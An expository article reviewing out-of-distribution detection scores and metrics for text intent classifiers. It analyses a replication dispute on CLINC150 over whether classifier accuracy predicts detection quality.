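# Does in-distribution accuracy predict out-of-distribution detection in text classifiers?

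## How a text classifier is used to detect inputs it was not trained for

A text classifier is a program that assigns each piece of text to one class from a fixed list. Voice assistants use one to work out what a user wants. Their classes are intents, the actions a user can ask for, such as "set alarm" or "transfer money", and the assistant acts on whichever intent the classifier picks.

Users do not know which requests a system supports. Zheng, Chen and Huang (2019), in *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems*, give the example of a smartphone without a Bluetooth module whose owner asks it to turn on the Bluetooth. No intent fits, but the classifier can only answer with an intent, and the phone supports many other requests of the form "turn on ... please". The classifier may well choose one of those and give it a high probability, and the phone would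 then do something its owner never asked for. It would be better for the phone to reply that it cannot turn on Bluetooth. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, add that identifying unsupported requests helps developers decide what to build next. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026), a comparison of ways to build production assistants, still calls recognising such requests "the central requirement for safe deployment".

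Developers can easily measure how well a classifier handles the requests it supports by running it on labelled examples they have set aside and counting the right answers. Measuring how well it will turn away everything else is much harder, because nobody can collect a fair sample of everything people might say to a phone. It would be convenient if accuracy on supported requests predicted how well a classifier detects unsupported ones. Researchers disagree about whether it does, partly because they compute and measure detection in different ways.

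An in-distribution (IND) input comes from the same source and the same classes as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input fits none of the trained classes or comes from another source. Papers on dialogue systems usually call IND inputs "in-domain" or "in-scope" and OOD inputs "out-of-domain" or "out-of-scope".

### From a sentence to a decision

*Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual pipeline for intent classification. The model's encoder converts the user's sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, called features. The encoder is typically a network such as BERT or RoBERTa, pretrained on large amounts of general text. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on their own labelled examples.

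A final layer multiplies the features by a matrix of weights and adds a constant for each class. This gives one number per class, the logit. With $K$ classes and logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ for an input $x$, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(y=i \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

If a classifier assigns three intents logits of 4, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1. Dividing each by the total gives rounded probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so the classifier predicts the first intent.

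Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class, averaged over the training examples. Every training example belongs to a known class, and the probabilities of the known classes sum to 1 for any input, so the classifier can't assign any probability to "none of these". One remedy is to add an extra class and train it on OOD examples, if the developers have any. The other, which is more relevant here, keeps the original classes and adds two steps at the end.

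The first added step computes a detection score $S(x)$, a number meant to be higher for more familiar inputs. The second compares the score with a threshold $\lambda$. If $S(x) \geq \lambda$, the system accepts the input and acts on the predicted class; otherwise, it rejects the input. Developers often choose $\lambda$ from IND data alone, for instance so that 95% of IND inputs are accepted. Zhang and colleagues instead tune it on a development set that also contains OOD examples, to maximise the sum of IND accuracy and the share of OOD inputs rejected.

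The class prediction is used to choose an intent, and the detection score is used to decide whether to accept the input. The classifier can assign the wrong intent to an input that passes the threshold, and an in-distribution request can fall below the threshold even when its predicted intent is correct.

### Four detection scores

The oldest of the scores in common use needs no extra computation at all. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

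$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_i \, p(y=i \mid x)$$

MSP uses only the probability of the predicted class, so it measures how strongly the classifier favors that class over the others. In the example above it is 0.94. Its minimum is $1/K$, when all classes are tied. One concern is overconfidence, since neural networks tend to give probabilities higher than the rate at which their predictions are correct, and no prediction is correct for an OOD input.

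Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, go back one step, to the logits. They define the energy of an input as

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

where $T$ is a temperature, a constant that one can set to 1. Low energy goes with familiar inputs, so the detection score is $-E(x)$. It depends on the overall height of the logits as well as on the gaps between them. Suppose one sentence produces logits of 4, 1 and 0 and another produces 2, −1 and −2. The gaps are identical, so softmax gives identical probabilities and MSP is 0.94 both times. The negative energies are about 4.07 and 2.07. Liu and colleagues put the relation into a formula: at $T=1$ the logarithm of MSP equals the energy plus the largest logit. Since the largest logit tends to be high and the energy low for IND inputs, the two terms pull against each other, and they argue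 that MSP loses useful information in the sum. Whether the height of the logits really does mark unfamiliar text is an empirical matter. The algebra only shows that softmax throws it away.

Distance scores skip the final layer. They look at where the features of a new input lie relative to the features of the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the training examples scatter around their own class means. Writing $h(x)$ for the features of an input, their score is

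$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \left[ -(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c) \right]$$

This is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. It uses the position of the features and, through the inverse matrix, the typical spread of a class in each direction. In one dimension, a deviation of 1 from the mean gives a squared distance of 0.25 if the standard deviation is 2, and 4 if the standard deviation is 0.5. The same deviation therefore adds less to the distance in a direction where ordinary examples vary a lot than in one where they hardly vary.

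Lee and colleagues justify the score by arguing that if the features of every class follow a Gaussian distribution with a shared covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. But a softmax classifier can also work well on features that are far from Gaussian, in which case the score relies on a poor description of the data. The score also needs enough data to estimate the covariance matrix, which has almost 300,000 distinct entries for 768 features. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) addresses intent classifiers with only a few examples per class. Like several other papers, it omits the minus sign and uses the distance itself as the score, which reverses the ranking so that a high value means an unfamiliar input.

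Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, drop the Gaussian assumption. They scale every feature vector to length 1, giving $z = h(x)/\lVert h(x) \rVert$, measure the distance from the new input to every training example, sort the distances and take the $k$-th smallest:

$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

Here $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest training example. The score depends on how densely the training data surround the new input, and it does not use the class labels. However, the system has to store the features of the training set and search them for each request. Zheng and colleagues use the name KNN for a different score, the plain distance to the nearest class.

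The four scores relate differently to accuracy, so whether accuracy predicts detection is a slightly different question for each. MSP and energy are computed from the same logits that determine the predicted class, so a change that alters one will usually alter the other. The nearest-neighbour score needs no final layer and can be computed on an encoder that was never trained on the intents, as *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) does. Such a detector has no classification accuracy until a classifier is added.

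### Accuracy, AUROC, AUPR and FPR95

In-distribution (IND) accuracy is the share of IND test inputs for which the correct class has the largest logit. The classifier normally cannot reject an input. Zhang and colleagues let it reject inputs and count a rejected IND input as an error, so their accuracy depends on the rejection threshold and is not directly comparable with accuracy measured the usual way.

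Accuracy does not depend on how far the highest logit is above the others. Doubling all the logits leaves every prediction unchanged but raises the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of nearly every input, by different amounts for different inputs. Accuracy is also measured without any out-of-distribution inputs. The definitions therefore do not tie accuracy to detection, and a classifier with perfect accuracy on its own classes could in principle score unfamiliar inputs in any way. If accuracy and detection are correlated in practice, the reason must be how training affects the features and logits.

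The most common measure of detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of one group that passes the threshold against the share of the other group that passes, for all possible thresholds. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that AUROC can be read as the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, so guessing gives 50%.

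Suppose three IND inputs have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD inputs have scores of 0.7 and 0.3. AUROC is the share of the six possible pairs of one IND and one OOD input in which the IND input scores higher, with a tie counted as half. The IND inputs at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than both OOD inputs, and the one at 0.6 scores higher only than the OOD input at 0.3. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 83%. Squaring all the scores would not change this result, because AUROC depends only on their order. Calling the OOD group positive instead of the IND group, and reversing the scores to match, would also give 83%, because the same five pairs would be correct.

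AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, lacks that symmetry. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are positive, and recall is the share of positive inputs that the detector flags. At any threshold, a detector that guesses at random has a precision equal to the share of positives in the test set, so this share is the chance level of AUPR. For our five scores, the chance level is 3/5, or 60%, with IND inputs as positives and 2/5, or 40%, with OOD inputs as positives.

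AUPR also changes with the choice of positive class, even when the detector and its scores stay the same. One standard way to compute AUPR is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each positive. With IND as the positive class, the ranking starts from the most familiar input. The IND examples are in places 1, 2 and 4, with precisions of 1, 1 and 3/4, so AUPR is 92%. With OOD as the positive class, the ranking starts from the least familiar input. The OOD examples are in places 1 and 3, with precisions of 1 and 2/3, so AUPR is 83%. Because of this dependence on the positive class, Hendrycks and Gimpel print the chance level beside every AUPR, a practice mostly dropped in later papers.

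FPR95, the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%, has two opposite definitions. Liu and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Uppaal and colleagues set the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of IND inputs, and report the share of OOD inputs that it wrongly accepts. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat OOD inputs as the positives, so they set the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs and report the share of IND inputs that the system wrongly rejects. Marek, Auvray and colleagues (2021) use the same definition in *OodGAN*. Zheng and colleagues count OOD inputs as positives for AUPR, but they describe the false-positive rate as false alarms at a guaranteed level of performance on IND data, which makes it hard to be sure which definition they use.

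Five inputs are too few for a 95% mark, but the same calculation works at 100%. A threshold that accepts all three IND inputs must be 0.6 or lower, so it also accepts the OOD input at 0.7. That is one of the two OOD inputs, an error rate of 50%. A threshold that rejects both OOD inputs must be above 0.7, so it also rejects the IND input at 0.6. That is one of the three IND inputs, an error rate of 33%. Lower is better in both versions, so it is easy to miss when they have been mixed up.

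### CLINC150

Most of the dispute over intents concerns one dataset, known as CLINC150. Larson and colleagues at the company Clinc built it because the datasets of the time could not be used to test rejection, since every example in them belonged to a known class. Zheng and colleagues and Marek and colleagues call the dataset OSQ, for "out-of-scope queries".

The dataset from Larson and colleagues has 150 intents in 10 domains, 15 in each, including banking, travel, kitchen and dining, and small talk. They first asked crowd workers to write questions and commands for an artificial assistant on given topics, and grouped the results into intents by hand. They then collected more queries for each intent by having workers rephrase existing ones or respond to short scenarios.

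| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| IND queries | 15,000 | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| OOD queries | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

Some of the OOD queries are mistakes, where a worker tried to write a query for one of the 150 intents but wrote one that matched none of them. Workers wrote the others in response to prompts on topics that Larson and colleagues found on Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, with at most four queries per prompt. These workers were trying to write unsupported requests, but only about 69% of their queries were out of scope, so someone who knew all 150 intents well had to check them.

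Since the same kind of worker wrote both groups in the same way, the OOD queries resemble the IND queries in style. For example, "Send a text to mom saying i'm on my way" belongs to an intent, but "Create a contact labeled mom" does not. Larson and colleagues kept all of each worker's IND queries in a single split so that a classifier could not benefit at test time from having seen that worker's habitual phrases in training. They divided the OOD queries by prompt for a similar reason.

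On this test set, the chance level of AUPR is 18% (1,000 out of 5,500) if OOD queries are the positives and 82% if IND queries are. An AUPR of 80% would therefore be strong under the first convention but slightly worse than guessing under the second. With OOD queries as positives, an FPR95 of 20% means that the assistant rejects 900 of 4,500 supported requests while catching 950 of 1,000 unsupported ones. With IND queries as positives, it means that the assistant accepts 4,275 supported requests but also 200 unsupported ones.

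*Agentic Clustering* (2026), a paper on automatically sorting texts into categories, uses the same test set of 5,500 queries. It keeps the OOD queries as a "none" class, whereas some earlier work on clustering discarded them.

### Kinds of unfamiliar input

An input can be unfamiliar in more than one way. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides the features of a text into semantic and background features. Semantic features vary with the class, as words of praise do between positive and negative film reviews. Background features, such as the film's genre and the review's length and formality, have the same distribution in every class. The division is a useful idealisation, though genre surely affects somewhat how people praise a film.

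In a semantic shift, the meaning of the input changes so that it fits none of the classes the classifier was trained on. For example, a flight-booking system might receive the request "can i get a meal voucher for the delay", and any class it assigns will be wrong. In a background shift, the classes still apply but the source, style or topic area has changed. For example, a classifier trained to tell positive from negative film reviews might receive "a beautifully written book, the best i have read this year". The correct label is still "positive", and the classifier may well find it, in which case rejecting the review would discard a correct answer. A detector that misses background shift fails by the usual metrics, though a user might never notice.

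OOD inputs can differ from the training data in both class and writing style, as when Uppaal and colleagues train on internet newsgroup posts and use CLINC150 queries as OOD inputs. Arora and colleagues categorize such cases by whichever of the two shifts is dominant.

Same-domain OOD inputs are requests that fall within the subject area of the training data but belong to no trained class. They are hard to detect because they combine a semantic shift with almost no background shift. Zhang and colleagues construct them by removing intents from a banking system. For example, they remove the intent for freezing an account but keep the one for blocked accounts. A customer who types "please put a freeze on my account" is then using banking vocabulary to make a request very close to the blocked-account intent. A request for an online TV show would be far easier for the same system to detect.

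For a single domain, CLINC150 contains few OOD queries on the same topic. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of its OOD queries and found 4 about banking and none about credit cards. It is less clear whether this holds for an assistant that covers all ten domains, as the query about a contact for mom suggests. Even so, differences in topic alone could account for a fair amount of a good detection score on this dataset.

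Zheng and Chen (2022), in *Accuracy on In-Domain Samples Matters When Building Out-of-Domain detectors*, argue that a classifier that is accurate on its own classes has usually learned good features and can therefore detect OOD inputs well too. Uppaal and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can raise accuracy on the trained classes while distance-based detection gets worse, so the more accurate of two classifiers may be the worse detector.

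## The claim that stronger intent classifiers detect better, and the dispute it came from

Zheng and Chen made their claim to explain a failed replication. With Minlie Huang, they had published a way of training intent classifiers to reject unsupported requests. Marek and colleagues re-implemented it and got much worse results on the same dataset, CLINC150. The two groups disagreed about the cause, and Zheng and Chen mainly suspected that Marek and colleagues' classifier was not accurate enough.

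### Training on generated sentences

The original paper, which Zheng and colleagues posted in 2019 and published in a journal in 2020, uses MSP as its detection score. Its training method is meant to stop the classifier from giving a high probability to unsupported requests that merely sound like supported ones. The loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{IND}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}\sim \text{OOD}}\big[-H(p(\cdot \mid \hat{x}))\big], \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

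The first term is the usual cross-entropy on labelled IND examples. The second uses OOD sentences $\hat{x}$ and contains the entropy $H$, which is largest when all classes are equally probable. Minimising the loss therefore pushes the classifier towards flat predictions on OOD sentences. This is called entropy regularisation. With 150 intents, a perfectly flat prediction has an MSP of 1/150, or 0.7%, which is below any sensible threshold. The constant $\alpha$ weights the second term. Zheng and colleagues set it to 1 and found the result was not sensitive to it.

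The second term needs OOD sentences, which are expensive to collect, so they generated their own. They wanted sentences that share words and phrasing with real requests but match no intent, because they considered these the hardest to detect and so the most useful to train on.

Their generator starts from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress a sentence into a vector (its latent code) and rebuild the sentence from that code. A second network learns to turn random noise into fake codes, while a third, the discriminator, learns to distinguish fake codes from real ones. As the fake codes become harder to distinguish, they decode into sentences that look more like real requests, and many of these might be requests the system supports. To prevent this, the generator incurs a loss whenever an auxiliary intent classifier can identify the intent of a decoded sentence. The generated sentences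 include "Please obtain French" and "How can make my phone get".

Zheng and colleagues generated as many sentences as there were IND training examples. Their intent classifier was a convolutional neural network (CNN), a fairly small network that detects patterns of two to five words. Trained on IND data alone, it had 92.61% accuracy and 92.86% AUROC. With the generated sentences added to its training data, accuracy rose to 93.31% and AUROC to 95.41%.

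### The re-implementation

Marek and colleagues were developing a generator of their own, OodGAN, which writes sentences word by word and needs no autoencoder. They wanted to compare it with the earlier method but found no public code, so they built that method from the paper's description. These are the CLINC150 results they printed, in percent:

| | AUROC | AUPR | FPR95 | FPR90 | IND accuracy |
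|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, as published | 95.4 | 98.9 | 25.0 | 10.1 | 93.3 |
| Original method, re-implemented | 88.79 | 58.22 | 36.49 | 26.87 | 88.00 |
| No OOD sentences in training | 90.89 | 97.99 | 28.11 | 20.98 | 89.04 |
| OodGAN | 91.24 | 97.79 | 26.07 | 19.29 | 90.11 |

FPR90 is the same measure as FPR95 with the threshold set at 90%.

They blamed the autoencoder. It reconstructed only 0.37% of the words in the validation sentences correctly, so the codes that the generator was imitating carried almost no information about real requests. That figure is strangely low, because an autoencoder that always output one common word, such as "my", would probably do better. Either theirs had failed completely, perhaps because of a bug, or 0.37% is a misprint for 37%. Even at 37%, the generated sentences would probably have been poor.

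### The reply

Zheng and Chen thought a weak classifier explained the poor detection. They argue that accurate classifiers detect better because they have learned good features, and they add that Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), who tested pretrained encoders, had reported similar observations.

They consider 88.00% a low accuracy for CLINC150, since their own simple CNN exceeds 93% and a classifier built on BERT reaches 97%. They also argue that entropy regularisation has very little effect on accuracy, citing earlier work including that of Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich. If that is right, bad generated sentences can't explain the low accuracy, and something must have been wrong with the classifier itself.

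Their other main evidence is the result for plain MSP, using a classifier trained only on IND data, with no generated sentences. It reached an AUROC of 92.86% in their experiments, and they say that most of five other papers report about 93%. The re-implementation was supposed to improve on plain MSP but scored four points lower. A fault that basic suggests checking the classifier before anything more elaborate.

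Marek and colleagues' own table supports part of this. Their classifier was weaker than the original CNN even before they added any OOD sentences, with an accuracy of 89.04% against 92.61%, so the autoencoder did not cause that initial gap.

Published results for plain MSP vary more than the reply's figure of about 93% suggests. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, one of the five papers, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) compared several encoders on CLINC150. MSP had an AUROC of 94.1% with a CNN modelled on the original one, 91.5% with counts of each word in the sentence, and 90.9% with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word. In *Energy-based Unknown Intent Detection with Data Manipulation*, also one of the five, Ouyang, Ye and colleagues (2021) got 95.5% with BERT. Marek and colleagues' 90.89% is at the low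 end of this range.

Zheng and Chen offer two further explanations. The first is that too many generated sentences may have overlapped with IND requests, which would train the classifier to assign low confidence to inputs it should recognise. They say Marek and colleagues trained the auxiliary classifier and then froze it, so it was too strong early on and the generator may have learned to ignore it. Zheng and Chen had seen a similar problem in their own work, and solved it by training the auxiliary classifier alongside the other networks and cleaning up the generated sentences afterwards. The second explanation is poor hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training. For example, Marek and colleagues used word vectors trained on Wikipedia, and Zheng and Chen recommend vectors trained on more text.

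The reply doesn't address a weakness in both explanations. Marek and colleagues describe the frozen auxiliary classifier and the Wikipedia vectors as parts of OodGAN. They say very little about how they set up their version of the earlier method, so it is unclear whether it shared these features. OodGAN, which had both features and a filter for sentences too close to IND requests, had a slightly higher AUROC than their plain classifier.

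### Two gaps that come partly from the metrics

The two sets of results differ most in AUPR, 58.22% against 98.9%, and Zheng and Chen quote this difference as part of the performance gap. Much of this difference probably comes only from which group each paper counted as positive.

Zheng and colleagues write that they treat OOD inputs as positives, but judging by most of their numbers, they seem to treat IND inputs as positives. The worst method in their CLINC150 table has an AUROC of 52.22%, barely better than guessing, and an AUPR of 82.79%. That AUPR is about the chance level with IND inputs as positives. With OOD inputs as positives, chance is only 18%, and a method that ranks almost at random could not reach 83%.

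Their results on a second dataset, collected from Samsung's Bixby assistant, are less consistent. Chance AUPR there is 75% if IND inputs are the positives and 25% if OOD inputs are. Most methods with an AUROC in the low seventies have an AUPR of around 86%, but one with an AUROC of 71.68% has an AUPR of 46.03%, which fits only if OOD inputs are the positives. The table also gives plain MSP an FPR90 of 86.42% and an FPR95 of 77.79%, which is impossible because lowering the required true positive rate from 95% to 90% can't raise the false positive rate. The AUPR in that row is also 86.42%, so the FPR90 looks like a copying mistake.

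Marek and colleagues also seem to have mixed the conventions. They say they treat OOD inputs as positives, which fits the re-implementation's AUPR of 58.22% but not their plain classifier's 97.99%. At the plain classifier's FPR90, catching 900 of the 1,000 OOD queries means wrongly flagging 20.98% of the 4,500 IND queries, or 944. Precision at that point is 900 out of 1,844, or 49%, and it can't exceed 51% while the detector catches the last 100 OOD queries. AUPR could therefore be at most about 95%, even if precision were perfect before the 900th OOD query.

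The convention makes a large difference to AUPR. Ouyang and colleagues report that MSP with BERT has an AUPR of 99.0% on CLINC150 with IND inputs as positives and 81.4% with OOD inputs as positives. Its AUROC of 95.5% is almost the same as that of the original method, so the published 98.9% probably corresponds to about 81% under the other convention. That would shrink the gap from 41 points to about 23, which is still large.

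The false-positive rates have a similar problem. The re-implementation has a worse AUROC and FPR90 than the plain MSP baseline in the original paper, but a better FPR95 (36.49% against 39.72%). Podolskiy and colleagues state that the original paper treats IND inputs as positive for this metric, whereas Marek and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive. On that reading, 36.49% is the share of supported requests wrongly rejected, and 39.72% is the share of unsupported requests wrongly accepted.

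We can't tell from these two numbers which detector is better. Podolskiy and colleagues report both versions, which are 31.2% and 50.7% for MSP with an LSTM. Comparing FPR90 between the papers is no more reliable. The comparison is easier within Marek and colleagues' table, where the re-implementation is worse than the plain classifier at both thresholds.

### Where the AUROC gap opens

AUROC doesn't depend on which group is positive, so the gap of 6.6 points between 95.41% and 88.79% is real. Since both groups also tested a classifier trained only on IND data, one can see how much of it was there before any generated sentences came in:

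| | AUROC, IND data only | AUROC, with generated sentences | Accuracy, IND data only | Accuracy, with generated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.86 | 95.41 | 92.61 | 93.31 |
| Re-implementation | 90.89 | 88.79 | 89.04 | 88.00 |
| Difference | 1.97 | 6.62 | 3.57 | 5.31 |

Only about 2.0 points of the 6.6-point difference in AUROC were already present in the plain classifiers. The other 4.6 appeared when the two groups added their generated sentences, which raised AUROC by 2.6 points in the original and lowered it by 2.1 in the re-implementation. For accuracy, by contrast, two thirds of the difference was already present in the plain classifiers.

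This fits Marek and colleagues' explanation better than Zheng and Chen's. A weak classifier could account for the initial 2.0 points, though even that isn't certain. In the original paper, a detector called ODIN rescales the plain CNN's logits and slightly perturbs its features before taking the maximum probability. It reaches an AUROC of 95.14%, 2.3 points above MSP, with the same trained network. So a difference of about 2 points can arise without any difference in accuracy.

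A weak classifier may also benefit less from generated sentences, in which case low accuracy would account for more of the gap. But OodGAN's sentences slightly improved Marek and colleagues' results on CLINC150, so their setup could at least benefit from them.

Other experiments also show that the choice of OOD sentences can affect detection when the encoder stays the same. Ouyang and colleagues generated OOD sentences by replacing the words in a request that mark its intent. For example, a question about someone's health plan became one about their health problems. Training on these sentences, with less weight on the ones that looked harmful, raised the AUROC of MSP with BERT from 95.5% to 97.2%. When they tried nearly 15,000 Wikipedia sentences with the energy score, its AUROC fell from 96.7% to 96.1%.

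Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) report a much larger effect in *Estimating Soft Labels for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection*, on which Yinhe Zheng is joint first author. They kept a quarter of the CLINC150 intents as IND classes, treated the rest as OOD, and fine-tuned BERT with an extra class for generated OOD sentences. They measured detection by the F1 score for OOD inputs, which combines precision and recall. F1 was 93.4% when they generated the sentences by replacing phrases in real requests, but 24.3% when they generated them from latent codes, following the method that Marek and colleagues had failed to reproduce. A related detector that used no generated sentences reached 91.8%. These results don't show that the original ones were wrong, because training with an extra class differs from entropy regularisation. They do show that sentences generated from latent codes can greatly worsen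 detection with a strong encoder, even when one of the method's inventors is involved.

The same paper gives reason to doubt the overlap explanation. Lang and colleagues had crowd workers check 1,000 sentences made by phrase replacement, and up to 39% still carried an IND intent. Yet phrase replacement was one of the two best methods they tried with ordinary labels. Overlap surely does some harm, and the partial labels they proposed as a remedy improved F1 slightly, but a large amount of overlap did not ruin detection here.

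### Bad training data could lower both numbers

Zheng and Chen's argument depends on entropy regularisation having little effect on accuracy. If training on poor OOD sentences can lower both accuracy and detection, then those sentences may be why a classifier does badly at both, rather than its low accuracy causing its poor detection.

The original paper contains some evidence that a less accurate classifier can be a better detector. When Zheng and colleagues tried entropy regularisation with IND sentences in which they had randomly replaced words, CLINC150 accuracy fell from 92.61% to 90.96%. With an unlabelled mixture of IND and OOD queries, it fell to 89.77%. Both drops are larger than the one Marek and colleagues saw, from 89.04% to 88.00%. Yet AUROC rose from 92.86% to 94.01% with the altered sentences and to 93.48% with the mixture.

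Marek and colleagues report a much bigger drop in accuracy on another dataset, ROSTD, which *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection* still used alongside CLINC150 in 2026. Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) built ROSTD in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* by adding about 4,590 OOD sentences to an existing collection of requests about alarms, reminders and the weather. They showed their writers examples of every intent to avoid, and kept a sentence only if two other people agreed it was OOD.

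On ROSTD, Marek and colleagues report 99.05% accuracy and 97.64% AUROC for the plain classifier. With sentences from the re-implemented generator, accuracy falls to 88.00% and AUROC to 88.67%. Taken at face value, this is the clearest sign that bad generated sentences lower accuracy and detection together. Given its high scores without those sentences, the classifier was probably not badly trained.

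But the row is suspicious. Its accuracy is identical to the re-implementation's accuracy on CLINC150, and its other four numbers are within about three and a half points of the CLINC150 ones, although ROSTD is much easier and has only 12 intents. The AUPR is also hard to believe. Marek and colleagues describe a ROSTD test set of 8,000 IND and 4,500 OOD examples. On that test set, the reported FPR90 and FPR95 imply a precision of 66% when the detector catches 90% of OOD inputs and 59% when it catches 95%. Precision is normally higher at lower recall, so the expected AUPR is well above 66%, but the reported value is 54.84%. On the CLINC150 test set, which has far fewer OOD inputs, the same error rates would give precisions of 43% and 36%, and an AUPR of 55% would be normal. The row may come from a second run on CLINC150, and it shouldn't be given much weight until someone repeats the experiment.

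OodGAN's row for ROSTD has no such problems. In that row, accuracy fell from 99.05% to 98.31%, while AUROC rose from 97.64% to 98.99%.

### Accuracy and AUROC across eleven methods

Testing the claim properly would require training one network to several levels of accuracy, for instance by stopping early or withholding some of the training data, and measuring detection at each level with the same score and the same OOD inputs. Zheng and Chen plot their CNN's accuracy rising during training, but they don't report how detection changed, and none of their experiments varies the classifier's strength.

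The closest substitute is in the original paper, where Zheng and colleagues report accuracy and AUROC for eleven methods in separate tables but don't relate the two. The table below puts them side by side, and the correlations that follow are new calculations from these published numbers.

The Bixby dataset consists of Chinese requests to the assistant, divided into 67 subject areas and 1,310 intents. Zheng and colleagues held out 310 random intents as OOD inputs and trained the classifier to predict only the subject area. Many of the OOD requests must therefore belong to a subject area the classifier knows, which makes them very hard to detect. The chat set contains 1,200 pieces of small talk and nonsense, which they used to test the classifiers trained on the Bixby data.

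| Method | CLINC150 accuracy | CLINC150 AUROC | Bixby accuracy | Bixby AUROC | Chat AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator trained on generated features | 70.43 | 52.22 | 84.68 | 58.06 | 69.80 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 82.36 | 67.14 | 89.73 | 45.65 | 73.85 |
| Distance to nearest class | 81.05 | 93.33 | 88.32 | 67.94 | 89.43 |
| One yes/no classifier per class | 91.84 | 94.24 | 89.20 | 71.68 | 93.03 |
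| Plain MSP | 92.61 | 92.86 | 91.19 | 72.66 | 88.41 |
| Entropy regularisation (ER), altered IND sentences | 90.96 | 94.01 | 91.22 | 73.24 | 96.28 |
| ER, unlabelled mixture | 89.77 | 93.48 | 90.41 | 33.71 | 92.76 |
| ER, generated sentences | 93.31 | 95.41 | 91.37 | 73.83 | 98.53 |
| ER, generator also given unlabelled data | 93.32 | 95.83 | 91.40 | 75.86 | 98.60 |
| ER, generator without noise in the autoencoder | 93.01 | 94.03 | 91.34 | 71.01 | 94.26 |
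| ER, generator trained without soft words | 93.10 | 93.85 | 90.96 | 72.09 | 94.08 |

("Soft words" are probabilities over the vocabulary, which the decoder passes to the auxiliary classifier in place of definite words to make training easier.)

On CLINC150, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC is 0.87, but this apparently strong support for Zheng and Chen depends heavily on the first two rows. Without those rows, the correlation is 0.43, and nine unrelated pairs of numbers would give a correlation at least that far from zero about a quarter of the time. On the Bixby data the correlation over all eleven methods is 0.29, and on the chat set it is 0.78.

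Rank correlations, which are less sensitive to extreme values, support the claim more strongly, at 0.80 on CLINC150 and 0.75 on the Bixby data. Methods near the top for accuracy tend to be near the top for AUROC, and the two best methods are the same on both measures and both datasets.

These numbers can't show that accuracy is the reason, because the rows differ in method as well as in the strength of the classifier. For example, Zheng and colleagues took the features for distance to the nearest class from the same trained network that they used for plain MSP. On CLINC150, distance detects better than plain MSP, with an AUROC of 93.33%, but its accuracy is 81.05%, compared with 92.61% for plain MSP. The lower accuracy presumably comes from using distance to choose the intent as well, not from a weaker network, although they don't say so.

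The Mahalanobis row uses that network too. The same features therefore give an AUROC of 92.86%, 93.33% or 67.14%, depending on the score, and one of the two rows behind the high correlation reflects a score that failed. Podolskiy and colleagues modelled their CNN on the original one and got an AUROC of 95.2% on CLINC150 with Mahalanobis distance, so the score need not have failed. The two implementations differ by 28 points, four times the difference that Zheng and Chen set out to explain.

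A fairer comparison uses only plain MSP and the six versions with entropy regularisation. These seven share the same type of network and detection score, and differ only in the OOD sentences used in training, if any. Their accuracy and detection have a correlation of 0.48 on CLINC150. On the Bixby data it is 0.92, but it falls to 0.46 without the unlabelled mixture. There seems to be a modest positive relationship, but it would also appear if better OOD sentences improved both accuracy and detection, with neither causing the other.

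The unlabelled mixture is the most extreme case in the table. On the Bixby data, it lowered accuracy only slightly, from 91.19% with plain MSP to 90.41%, but lowered AUROC from 72.66% to 33.71%. An AUROC that far below 50% means that the classifier usually gave supported requests lower scores than unsupported ones. The mixture came from the logs of real users and must have contained many supported requests, so entropy regularisation probably flattened the classifier's probabilities for those as well. Flattening doesn't have to change which class comes first, which would explain why accuracy hardly moved. This explanation can't be complete, since the CLINC150 mixture was about 98% IND queries and AUROC there went up slightly.

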